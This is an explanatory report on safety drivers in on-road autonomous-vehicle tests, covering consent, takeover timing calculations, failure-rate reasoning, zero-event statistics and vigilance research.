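# Safety drivers in on-road tests of autonomous vehicles: what human supervision can and cannot guarantee the public

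## What a safety driver does and who needs protecting

A safety driver is a trained person who rides in an automated vehicle during a test, watches how it drives and takes control if it errs. Companies and universities use safety drivers because the software they are testing is unfinished. They test it largely to find its mistakes, and someone has to keep those mistakes from hurting people in the street. Safety drivers are also called backup drivers, test drivers, safety operators or fallback test drivers.

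One such test took place at a crosswalk on the campus of the University of Alcalá, near Madrid. A pedestrian stood on the pavement, facing away from the road, while a car approached at 30 km/h under computer control. When the car reached a set point, a researcher told the pedestrian to turn round and walk to the crosswalk. A safety driver sat in the driver's seat, behind a lowered sun visor. The pedestrian already knew that the driver had orders to leave the controls alone unless there was a threat of "critical and imminent damage".

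Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, took 32 volunteers through this scene. In the first run the car drove past without stopping, so that the volunteers would believe it might do so again. In the next four runs, the software always braked the car to a halt, starting 40 or 20 metres before the stop point, but nobody told the volunteers this in advance. The driver never had to intervene. The researchers told the volunteers that the driver was there only to satisfy the law, but in the paper they cite both law and safety. Safety was a real reason because, if the brakes had not come on at the 20-metre mark, the car would have reached the crosswalk about 2.4 seconds later, and the driver would have had to stop it.

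### Who can stop the vehicle

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guide, describes the safety driver's work as anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle during them. The driver controls the vehicle with the ordinary brake, accelerator, steering wheel and gear selector. While the automated system is driving, the safety driver has no other duty.

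The Alcalá car also carried a system supervisor, who sat in the rear and watched the automated system. Some system supervisors have their own emergency stop. Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) credits Google with pioneering the two-person crew and argues that the second person can watch the road while the driver shifts in the seat or looks away for a couple of seconds, and that company makes the work less dull. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing, with a clear division of labour and each free to raise a concern.

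A remote operator supervises from outside the vehicle, sometimes because the vehicle has no driver's seat. The November 2023 text of the UK government's *Code of Practice* allows this on public roads if the operator can override the automated system at any time. The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), which carries the code, records a June 2026 revision to the safety driver requirements. Away from public roads, for vehicles that cannot exceed 15 mph, the 2023 minimum is an operator with an emergency stop control, which can halt the vehicle but cannot steer it round anybody. A remote operator also has to cope with delay or complete loss of the communications link. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) excludes remote test driving on the grounds that too little was known about it for even preliminary guidance.

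### Why a car designed to drive itself needs a supervisor

SAE International, an engineering standards body, also publishes the usual vocabulary for automated driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, a human is responsible for the driving and the technology assists. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, but a human must take over when the system issues a request. Within set conditions, such as the centre of one city, a Level 4 system should cope with its own failures, for instance by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. A Level 5 system should be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

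These levels describe what the manufacturer intends the car to do, not how well it drives. SAE International's *J3016* (2018) states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A car that its developers intend to sell as a Level 4 taxi is a Level 4 prototype from its first day on the road, however badly it drives. The industry definition of a fallback test driver therefore covers prototypes at Levels 3, 4 and 5. Unlike the "fallback-ready user" of a Level 3 car, who uses a finished feature and responds to its requests to intervene, the test driver supervises a system whose faults have not all been identified.

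A prototype designed for a higher level of automation may give its safety driver less warning. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. In the drivers' experience, a Level 3 system handed over control when it met a situation it could not manage, while a Level 4 system went into what its software defined as a safe state, for example by pulling over, and left the driver to step in. Neither could handle everything on public roads, so the drivers had to judge constantly for themselves whether the car could cope, and take over before danger arrived.

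### Participants, passengers and bystanders

The people around a test vehicle differ in how much they know about it and in whether they agreed to meet it.

Recruited participants know the most about the test. At Alcalá they were adults who signed a consent form and heard a fixed briefing. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) assured the 18 participants in a follow-up at the same university that they could stop at any time (*Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*). But the value of such consent depends on what the briefing tells participants. The Alcalá volunteers agreed to walk in front of a car without knowing that it would always brake, and with only a partial explanation of why the driver was there.

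Passengers on trial services choose to board, but once the vehicle is moving they depend on its driver, whether human or automated. They may have no human supervisor. Britain has created a separate pilot scheme for passenger vehicles with no safety driver. Its permit rules took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads* (2026). The UK government's *Interacting with self-driving vehicles* confirms that trials with a safety driver remain under the code of practice.

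Bystanders have not agreed to take part in a test. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), a University of Waterloo study, classes the people who happened to cross the vehicle's path as "involuntary" participants. Signs on the road and the vehicle told them about the study, and a human drove the car, which was disguised as self-driving. Pedestrians at the Carlos III University campus outside Madrid knew less about the study there, although they met a real autonomous vehicle. It drove repeatedly through a stream of students and local residents, and the researchers did not tell them about the data collection because they wanted to keep conditions realistic, as *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports.

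When a test fleet drives in ordinary traffic, nearly everyone outside the vehicles is a bystander. Templeton, writing in the year that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, concedes that such testing puts the public at risk, but defends it by comparison with other risks people accept. They share the road with novice drivers supervised by an instructor, who may have a second brake pedal, and they accept pizza delivery, which also injures people and whose only benefit to society is dinner. Templeton argues that the test imposes no special danger if the car and safety driver together do no worse than an ordinary motorist.

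That is a reasonable standard for average risk, but it does not address the complaint about consent. It also requires measuring the combined performance of car and driver, which Templeton admits is hard. Trials with volunteers do not directly measure the risk to bystanders either, because few of the people the UK government singles out for special consideration, who include children, horse riders and people with impaired sight, hearing or mobility, resemble a briefed adult waiting for a researcher's signal.

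### Limits, separation and takeover

Researchers can protect people by limiting what the vehicle can do. The Alcalá team fixed the route, the approach speed and the braking profile. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) describes a study in a car park at Toyota Stadium in Japan, where researchers limited a car with a hidden human driver to 8 km/h. A speed limit in the vehicle's firmware works whether or not anyone is paying attention. A scripted braking profile gives less assurance, because it protects no one if the braking fails.

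*Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) points out that real-world studies have covered only a narrow range of vehicle behaviour because researchers kept speeds low for safety. Its own experiment used simulated cars travelling at 35 mph.

Separation means keeping people out of the vehicle's path. At Toyota Stadium the researchers closed the car park to the public. Others set a stand-off distance, the minimum distance participants must keep from the lane. As long as people stay where they should, separation does not depend on software or anyone's reactions. A company testing in city traffic can use very little separation, because the purpose is to drive among other road users.

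If the vehicle's limits do not prevent it from endangering someone, the only protection left is for the safety driver to take over. This is the most flexible protection, because a driver can respond to a fault that no engineer foresaw, but it depends on what one person notices and does within a few seconds.

Most trials combine these protections, but they may rely on some more than others. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a small vehicle that was sometimes programmed not to yield. To make that possible, they removed pedestrians from the depth images used by the vehicle's standard collision-avoidance software. They relied instead on a dead man's handle, which cut power to the motors if a person on board let go. They also capped the speed at 0.2 metres per second, so the vehicle would travel only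 20 centimetres if the operator hesitated for a full second. The operator stopped the vehicle three times, and it hit nobody. The pedestrians involved later said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the handle. The result is reassuring about human takeover at very low speed, but it also shows people taking risks because they trust the operator to step in.

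### The steps of a takeover

A takeover is the whole act of noticing a problem, deciding to act and gaining effective control. At a crosswalk it runs in this order:

1. The driver sees the pedestrian, which requires eyes on the road and a clear view.
2. The driver recognises that the automated system is not going to deal with the situation.
3. The driver decides to intervene.
4. The driver moves, bringing a foot to the brake or hands to the wheel.
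5. The vehicle responds, and slows or turns enough to miss the pedestrian.

Supervising differs most from driving at step 2. A motorist who sees a pedestrian knows whether the car is about to brake, because the motorist does the braking, but a safety driver has to predict what a machine will do. At Alcalá, before the car was 20 metres out, even a perfectly attentive driver could not have told by watching whether it would brake at that point or not at all.

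The driver's instructions affect step 3. Telling the driver to wait until damage is imminent keeps them from spoiling the experiment, but it uses up time that the later steps may need. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium instead wants drivers to expect failure and take control before a situation becomes unsafe. This leads to some unnecessary interventions, which seem worth accepting in a test among bystanders.

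The machinery carries out step 5. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a British specification for trials with a supervisor in the vehicle, covers assurance that the override works well enough to count as a safety measure. Such assurance matters because SAE International allows that a Level 4 system may delay handing back control, for example in a tight curve, to smooth the transition. That may suit a finished car with an inattentive owner, but in a prototype the same delay could keep a driver who had done everything right from regaining control in time.

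The early steps are easier when the vehicle issues a takeover request, a signal that the human should promptly resume driving. The driver then knows that something is wrong, but still has to look up and work out what it is. A request also lets the vehicle detect when nobody responds and stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

A silent failure is an error that comes with no warning. The software may have failed to detect a pedestrian or, in SAE International's example, a suspension part that the system cannot monitor may have broken. The driver must then complete the first two steps unaided. Because the vehicle has issued no takeover request, it will not detect a lack of response from the driver and stop. The UK government requires safety drivers to be ready for silent failures by monitoring both the traffic and the vehicle, so that they can resume control without a takeover request.

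Engineers can add audible warnings for some failures that would otherwise be silent. Templeton suggests a tone whenever the software dismisses a detected object as a sensor error, but acknowledges that this could cause frequent false alarms and lead drivers to look away because they trust the car to beep. The tone would not sound for errors that the software cannot detect.

A guarantee that the safety driver will protect the public would need all five steps to succeed, on every occasion, before the vehicle reaches the person in front of it. The question is how close human supervision can come to that, and under what conditions. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat car and supervisor as one combined system. The supervisor must be alert enough to respond in time and must handle the failure properly, and the failures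 must be of a kind and frequency that a human can supervise. The rate of failures that get past both car and human then includes a product:

rate of failures by the automated system × share of those failures that the supervisor does not correct

The car's error rate and the driver's rate of missing errors are linked, because the driver has less to do as the car improves and finds it harder to stay ready. In a hypothetical example, a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in 100 of them, which leaves one uncorrected error per 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the car so that it errs only every 10,000 miles. If the driver now misses one error in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors is the same as before, and if the driver misses one in five, the rate doubles.

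## Calculating whether a human can intervene in time

Whether a safety driver corrects an error depends partly on attention and partly on distance. Some errors leave so little room that even an attentive driver could not stop the car in time. When a car fails to brake for a crosswalk, basic physics is enough to calculate how long the driver has to intervene.

### Stopping distance

A car that has to stop covers ground in two stages. While the driver is noticing the problem and reaching for the brake, the car carries on at its original speed *v*, and in *t* seconds it travels a distance *vt*. Braking at a steady deceleration *a* then takes *v/a* seconds. The average speed during that time is *v*/2, so the car travels another *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is:

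*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

For an ordinary motorist, *t* starts when a hazard comes into view. For a safety driver facing a silent failure, it makes more sense to start *t* when the vehicle should have acted, because nothing has gone wrong before then. The delay then covers every step of the takeover until the brakes reach full force.

Take a car travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, and assume that emergency braking slows it by 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road. The braking stage takes:

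8.33² / (2 × 7) ≈ 5.0 metres

At Alcalá, Izquierdo and colleagues programmed the car to start braking either 40 or 20 metres from the crosswalk. If the software failed to brake, the driver would need the last 5 metres for emergency braking. With the 40-metre braking point, that leaves 35 metres in which to notice the failure and act, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds. With the 20-metre point, the driver has 15 metres, or 1.8 seconds.

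Crash investigators often assume that a motorist takes 1.5 seconds to react to a hazard. A safety driver who reacted that quickly from the 20-metre mark would stop the car with 0.3 seconds to spare. But the 1.5 seconds doesn't include the time needed to notice that the car is not reacting. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman estimates that people respond in a fraction of a second at best, but may need tens of seconds in complicated situations that require thought. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments that measured takeover times under many conditions.

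Being slightly late matters a great deal. If the driver takes *t* seconds from a point *D* metres away, the car reaches the crosswalk at a speed of:

√(*v*² − 2*a*(*D* − *vt*))

A car travelling at 30 km/h, 20 metres from the crosswalk, reaches it at 12 km/h if braking is delayed by 1.9 seconds, at about 17 km/h if the delay is 2.0 seconds, and at 24 km/h if it is 2.2 seconds. With a delay of 2.4 seconds, the car arrives at its full 30 km/h, before the brakes take effect. About 0.6 seconds therefore separates a safe stop from a collision at full speed. The change is so abrupt because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and a car that brakes late reaches the crosswalk before it has covered them.

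The car's speed has a large effect on the time available, as the same calculation shows for three speeds:

| Speed | Braking distance | Time to notice and act from 40 m | Time to notice and act from 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 1.2 m | 9.3 s | 4.5 s |
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 4.2 s | 1.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 1.9 s | 0.4 s |

A faster car needs more room to brake and covers the remaining distance sooner. At 50 km/h, a driver who learns only at the 20-metre mark that the car is not braking cannot stop it in time. If a wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s², the driver of the 30 km/h car has 1.4 seconds from the 20-metre mark to start braking, instead of 1.8.

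*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives the example of a car approaching an obstruction in its lane. By the time the driver is sure that the car will not slow down, it may be too late to brake. The driver would then have to change lanes suddenly, which is harder than braking and works only if the next lane is empty.

### Noticing that the car has not braked

The driver may spend much of the 4.2 seconds available from 40 metres finding out that anything is wrong. To stop from 30 km/h in 40 metres, a car needs to slow by only about 0.87 m/s². After one second, a car braking as planned would be travelling at about 27 km/h, while a car that had failed to brake would still be at 30 km/h and less than half a metre further ahead. A driver watching the pedestrian, as they should be, is unlikely to see a difference that small. The driver might feel the car begin to brake, but in a silent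 failure they would have to notice that a slight push had not come, at a moment they may not be able to predict.

Suppose the driver recognises a failure to brake once the car is going 6 km/h faster than it should be. If gentle braking was planned from 40 metres, recognition takes about two seconds and leaves a little over two seconds to decide and act. Braking planned from 20 metres has to be twice as strong, so the driver notices its absence in about one second but then has only 0.8 seconds left. Late, hard braking is therefore more dangerous to supervise, even though its absence is easier to notice.

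In a scripted trial, researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the driver a fixed rule. If the car should start braking at 40 metres, the driver could brake whenever it has not visibly slowed by 30 metres, with 3.0 seconds left. Some of those interventions would be unnecessary. City streets have no markers for these distances, so the driver has to judge each approach from experience of how the car normally behaves.

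Another remedy is to show the driver what the software has detected. In *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing*, Koopman (2018) suggests a windscreen display that outlines each pedestrian the car has recognised. A missing outline would warn the driver before the car was due to brake. A driver who noticed it 60 metres from the crosswalk would have 6.6 seconds to act. The display would not help if the software had detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would wait, or if the brakes were faulty.

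A company can use these calculations to set a minimum time that its cars must give the driver to react, but it also has to check that the cars meet it. When Koopman reviewed the UK government's 2015 code of practice for testing, he approved of its attention to reaction time but wanted testers to collect data on whether cars were giving drivers enough time on the road. It is easy to overestimate the margin because the calculation assumes an alert driver, and a distracted one takes longer to react.

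### Stand-off distance

How well a stand-off distance protects participants depends on what goes wrong. Suppose participants stand 1.6 metres from the lane, and a car travelling along the near edge of the lane at 30 km/h suddenly heads 10 degrees towards them. Its sideways speed is:

8.33 × sin 10° ≈ 1.45 metres per second

It covers the 1.6 metres in about 1.1 seconds. A car in the middle of the lane, with 0.6 metres free beside it, would take another 0.4 seconds.

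A driver trying to stop the car has less than the full 1.1 seconds to react. The car travels 9.2 metres along its new path before it reaches the participant, and emergency braking takes 5.0 metres of that, which leaves the driver about half a second to apply the brakes. A driver with a 1.5-second reaction time could stop in time only if the participant stood at least about 3.0 metres from the lane. Steering back towards the lane might take less room than stopping, but the driver would still have to start almost at once.

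A car 20 degrees off course would cover the 1.6 metres even sooner, in less than 0.6 seconds. Koopman argues that even professional drivers will struggle to correct some sudden swerves, and that engineers should treat such behaviour as a design defect and nobody should blame the supervisor for it. Lowering the speed helps much more than quicker reactions could. At 8 km/h, the limit in the Toyota Stadium study, a car 10 degrees off course would take about four seconds to cover the same distance.

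The participant may also move into the car's path. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 1.1 seconds to reach a lane 1.6 metres away, and a car at 30 km/h travels 9.5 metres in that time. If the person sets off when the car is 9.5 metres away, they arrive together, before a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has touched the brake.

With a stand-off distance of this size, a participant can shift their weight or take half a step forward, and the car can wander by 30 centimetres, without any danger of contact. The distance also makes an unexpected movement easier to recognise, because nobody should be inside the line. But at 30 km/h it does not give the safety driver time to avoid hitting a participant who walks into the road, or to stop a car that leaves its lane. Those cases require a greater distance, a lower speed or a solid barrier.

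### Why a better car can be harder to supervise

The calculations above cover a single failure, with a driver who is watching. Over a whole test programme, the danger depends on the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver misses, as Koopman and Osyk describe. In the invented figures below, that product is highest midway through the car's development.

| State of the car (invented figures) | Dangerous failures by the car | Share that the driver misses | Uncorrected failures |
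|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 per 10 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Middling | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 1 per 20,000 miles |
| Good | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 1 per 100,000 miles |

Between the poor car and the middling one, failures become 100 times rarer, but the driver becomes 500 times more likely to miss each one, so the rate of uncorrected failures rises fivefold. Engineers who looked only at the software would see a large improvement. Between the middling car and the good one, failures become ten times rarer and the driver's chance of missing each one only doubles, so the rate of uncorrected failures falls back to the poor car's level.

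Risk rises whenever the driver's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the car's failure rate falls. Risk cannot keep rising this way, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%. Once the car alone fails less often than a human motorist, it would be no more dangerous than ordinary driving even with a completely inattentive safety driver, provided the driver did not interfere.

Koopman uses stop signs to explain why the driver becomes less ready to intervene. If a car obeys only half of them, the person supervising it will be ready to brake at every one, but if it has obeyed 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. The driver has learned, correctly, that this car nearly always stops, and has not necessarily become careless about driving in general.

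Summarizing the 2019 paper's argument, Koopman describes five ranges of reliability. A car that tries to leave the road every few seconds should not be on a public road. With a car that fails moderately often, the driver expects trouble and stays alert, and the main dangers are fatigue and a badly executed response. When failures become infrequent, supervision enters what Koopman calls a "valley", where the car still needs a human but the human is no longer ready to respond. A car that fails very infrequently may be acceptable even with a less attentive driver, particularly if it can detect most of its own failures and give a warning. With a car that essentially never fails, the driver is there in case the developers are wrong about its reliability.

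A company should therefore not relax supervision just because its cars have improved. A test manager who sees fewer interventions might conclude that one person could do the work of two, or that shifts could be longer. Koopman argues instead that as the technology moves from the immature to the moderately mature stage, companies should check safety drivers' attention more strictly and have them continually practice taking over.

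Koopman and Osyk's argument is a good reason to measure how drivers perform at each stage, but it does not prove that every test programme passes through a more dangerous middle period. Koopman calls the curves hypothetical, and the peak in the invented figures above depends on what they assume about the poor car's driver. They assume this driver corrects 9,999 of every 10,000 failures, which is a demanding standard for someone intervening every ten miles. If the driver instead missed one failure in 1,000, the poor car would have one uncorrected failure per 10,000 miles. That rate would fall steadily as the car improved, to one in 20,000 miles and then one in 100,000. Falling attention would still cancel out much of the engineers' progress, but there would be no peak.

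There is some evidence that attention does decline. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people act as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. An infrared camera recorded the direction of each driver's head, and the researchers compared this with the positions of pedestrians and vehicles detected by the car. They classed attention as low in 10 of the 25 cases, and they report that it gradually fell as drivers grew used to the technology. But head direction is only a rough guide to what a person has noticed, and the study did not compare cars with different failure rates. It supports the idea that familiarity reduces attention, but does not show how steeply attention falls.

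### Conditions for credible supervision

Koopman and Osyk present their three requirements for the car and supervisor as conditions for a credible safety case, a structured argument that the testing is acceptably safe. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond to a failure in time. The argument that the supervisor can do this should include the stopping-distance calculation and evidence of how drivers react during actual test shifts.

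The supervisor must also manage the failure adequately, which requires the skill to choose and carry out the right response as well as quick reactions. A driver who notices at once that the car is heading for a pedestrian but then swerves into a cyclist has not met this condition.

Finally, how often the car fails, and in what ways, must be compatible with human supervision. A car that may veer 10 degrees towards the pavement at 30 km/h does not meet this condition, however good its driver is. Nor does a car whose failures are common enough to be dangerous but too rare to keep the driver ready.

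This goes further than the strategy in Koopman's 2018 essay, which called for a company to ensure that its driver was paying attention and had time to react, and that the vehicle would respond to the driver. That strategy set no condition on whether the automated system failed, provided that the system gave up control when the driver took over. By 2019, the type and frequency of failures had become a separate condition.

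*Safety Drivers for Robocars* more optimistically compares safety drivers to motorists using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The motorist supervises the car's speed instead of working the pedals, and society does not regard the product as a danger to the public. The comparison shows that people can supervise some automation acceptably. It is weaker for a prototype that also steers, because a motorist using only cruise control still has to steer, which keeps their eyes on the road.

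Koopman shares Templeton's standard, the ordinary motorist, but puts more weight on making the company show in advance how it will meet it.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the two rates gives a count of uncorrected failures, not injuries. A car that fails to respond to an empty crosswalk hasn't hurt anyone. To estimate injuries, a company would have to multiply again by the chance that someone is in the way and the car hits them hard enough to injure them. That chance is much higher outside a school than on an empty road at night, so the same car and driver can present very different risks on different routes.

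The product also omits harm the driver causes by intervening when nothing was wrong, for instance by braking sharply in front of a close-following van. Koopman and Osyk allow for such additions, since they describe the total failure rate as including the product.

A single average intervention rate can hide the most dangerous failures. Koopman expects drivers to learn how the car behaves in each situation, so that they watch closely at the exit ramps where it has trouble and relax at the traffic lights it has always handled correctly. For example, a car might make a dangerous error at an exit ramp every 100 miles, of which its driver misses one in 1,000, and run a stop sign every 5,000 miles, of which its driver misses one in four. Stop signs would then account for only about one in 50 failures, but five in six uncorrected ones. If the company reported one combined intervention rate, it would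 reflect almost entirely the driver's interventions at exit ramps.

The driver's miss rate also has to be measured on the kinds of failures the car actually has. Low sun or heavy rain may hide a pedestrian from the cameras and the driver at the same time. A company that tests its drivers with staged failures on a clear day may find that they miss very few, and then multiply by a miss rate that is much too low for the conditions in which the car fails.

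### What a record without injuries can establish

Nobody knows these rates in advance. Researchers usually have a record of trials in which no one was harmed, and a simple formula gives the largest risk consistent with that record.

Let *p* be the chance of harm in each trial. The chance of completing *n* trials without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

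(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for series of more than 30 patients. After 100 trials without harm, the upper bound is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. At Alcalá, 32 volunteers each met the car in four runs in which it braked. Those 128 encounters give an upper bound of about 2.3%, or one in 43.

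The absence of collisions alone cannot rule out a risk as high as one volunteer hit in 43, but this does not mean the Alcalá car's risk was likely to be that high. The formula ignores everything else researchers know, such as the car's speed and the condition of its brakes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises reliance on the upper bound for this reason, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions when people use them in further calculations. It recommends combining the record with the other available information and presenting the whole range of uncertainty. For a vehicle that moves at 0.2 metres per second, the speed cap is much better evidence of safety than the number of crossings.

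Under the rule, testing for deaths in ordinary traffic requires very long distances. RAND, an American research institute, puts the death rate on US roads in 2013 at 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its test fleet was no worse, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Google had 55 autonomous vehicles when RAND was writing. If each had driven 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have taken 100 years to cover that distance.

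The formula also requires independent trials with the same probability of harm, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. A test programme easily breaks both requirements. Engineers change the software, managers move the cars to harder streets, and drivers become accustomed to the work. A hundred runs past the same crosswalk in the same weather may provide little more evidence than a single run. Koopman (2019) similarly objects to statistics from road tests because some software failures are neither random nor independent, and because safety often depends on unusual cases that a test may never include.

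Koopman's 2018 slides illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise every million miles. The first is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, its engineers would see each kind about ten times and could fix them all. The second is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. Over the same distance, its engineers would see only about 1% of them, and fixing those would extend the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. Its safety drivers would also meet nearly every failure for the first time, with no practised response.

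A clean record is even less informative about the driver, because only trials in which the driver had to act are relevant, and there may be few or none. The driver at Alcalá never had to intervene, so the 128 encounters contain no evidence about whether the driver would have stopped the car in time. In Soni and Fox's study, the operator stopped the vehicle three times in 540 crossings. Three successes are too few for the approximation 3/*n*, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 63% on the operator's chance of missing a failure.

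To show that a driver misses fewer than one failure in 20, a company would need to see the driver correct about 60 failures in a row. The middling car in the invented example, which fails every 1,000 miles, would have to drive 60,000 miles to produce that many failures, and the good car would have to drive 600,000. Staging failures would produce the evidence sooner, but a driver who knows that the company is staging them may be more alert than one on an ordinary shift.

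## Experiments on attention and takeover

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and his experiments began a line of research on people watching for rare events over long periods, as safety drivers do for most of a shift.

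### Watching for something rare

In Mackworth's "Clock Test" (1948), people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review, reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other tasks and named it the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. A safety driver could therefore spend most of a several-hour shift at the lower level of accuracy, unless breaks restored some of the loss.

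Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, used a driving simulator to look for a similar decline. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected. By the end they detected 30% fewer than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, although the car did all the driving.

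In laboratory experiments, observers detect signals faster and more accurately when the signals are frequent and regular. The failures a safety driver must catch are irregular and become rarer as the car improves, so the experiments support Koopman and Osyk's assumption that the driver misses a larger share of failures as they become rarer. The experiments do not show how large this effect is in a car.

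Observers who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare, so the benefits of practice seem to carry over. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a task for several hundred trials until their responses became automatic. Their performance then held steady throughout the watch. A company could try similar training by staging many failures on a closed track before its drivers start work in traffic, but laboratory watches cannot show how much of the benefit would remain after weeks of uneventful driving.

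The effect of a busy street is harder to predict. When researchers gave observers between 6 and 36 sources to watch, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although it was far from perfect throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined more steeply than usual, starting from the first signal.

### Failing to see and failing to act

An observer who misses a signal may not have perceived it, or may have perceived something and judged it too doubtful to report. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities using two rates: *H*, the share of real signals that the observer reports, and *F*, the share of harmless events that the observer reports by mistake. In the usual version of the theory, the observer's sensitivity is:

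*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If an observer becomes less willing to report anything, *H* and *F* both fall but *d′* stays the same.

In many vigilance experiments, observers remained just as sensitive to signals but became more reluctant to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events.

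For a safety driver, reporting a signal means intervening. Suppose a driver intervenes in 90% of dangerous approaches to a crosswalk and in 10% of safe ones. The driver then becomes more reluctant to intervene, and needless interventions fall to 2% of safe approaches. If sensitivity has not changed, the driver now intervenes in only about 69% of dangerous approaches and misses 31%, up from 10%. A company could cause this shift by pressing its drivers to stop interrupting tests, and a camera tracking their eyes would not detect it.

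### Complacency about a reliable system

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who, unlike Mackworth's observers, had an automated system to rely on. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

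For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures than those whose rate kept changing. The researchers described this as the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance.

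When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This is good evidence for giving safety drivers no other duty while the automated system is driving. A driver who also takes notes for the engineers or looks at a phone faces the same conditions that produced complacency. The operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash was similarly distracted.

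Despite this result, a driver with a single task may become inattentive. Mackworth's observers and the participants in the 40-minute simulated drive also had only one task, and their performance declined. The experiments differed in how long people watched and how easy the signals were to see, so they alone cannot establish which result a safety driver's performance would more closely resemble.

### How long people take to take over

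Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from a warning, or from a critical event on the road, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

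Part of this spread comes from comparing different experiments. To isolate the effect of each factor, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert* | 1.19 s longer |
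| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover, instead of first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Takeover request, instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual-only request* | 1.41 s shorter |
| Takeover request that the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s shorter |

*Five or fewer studies.

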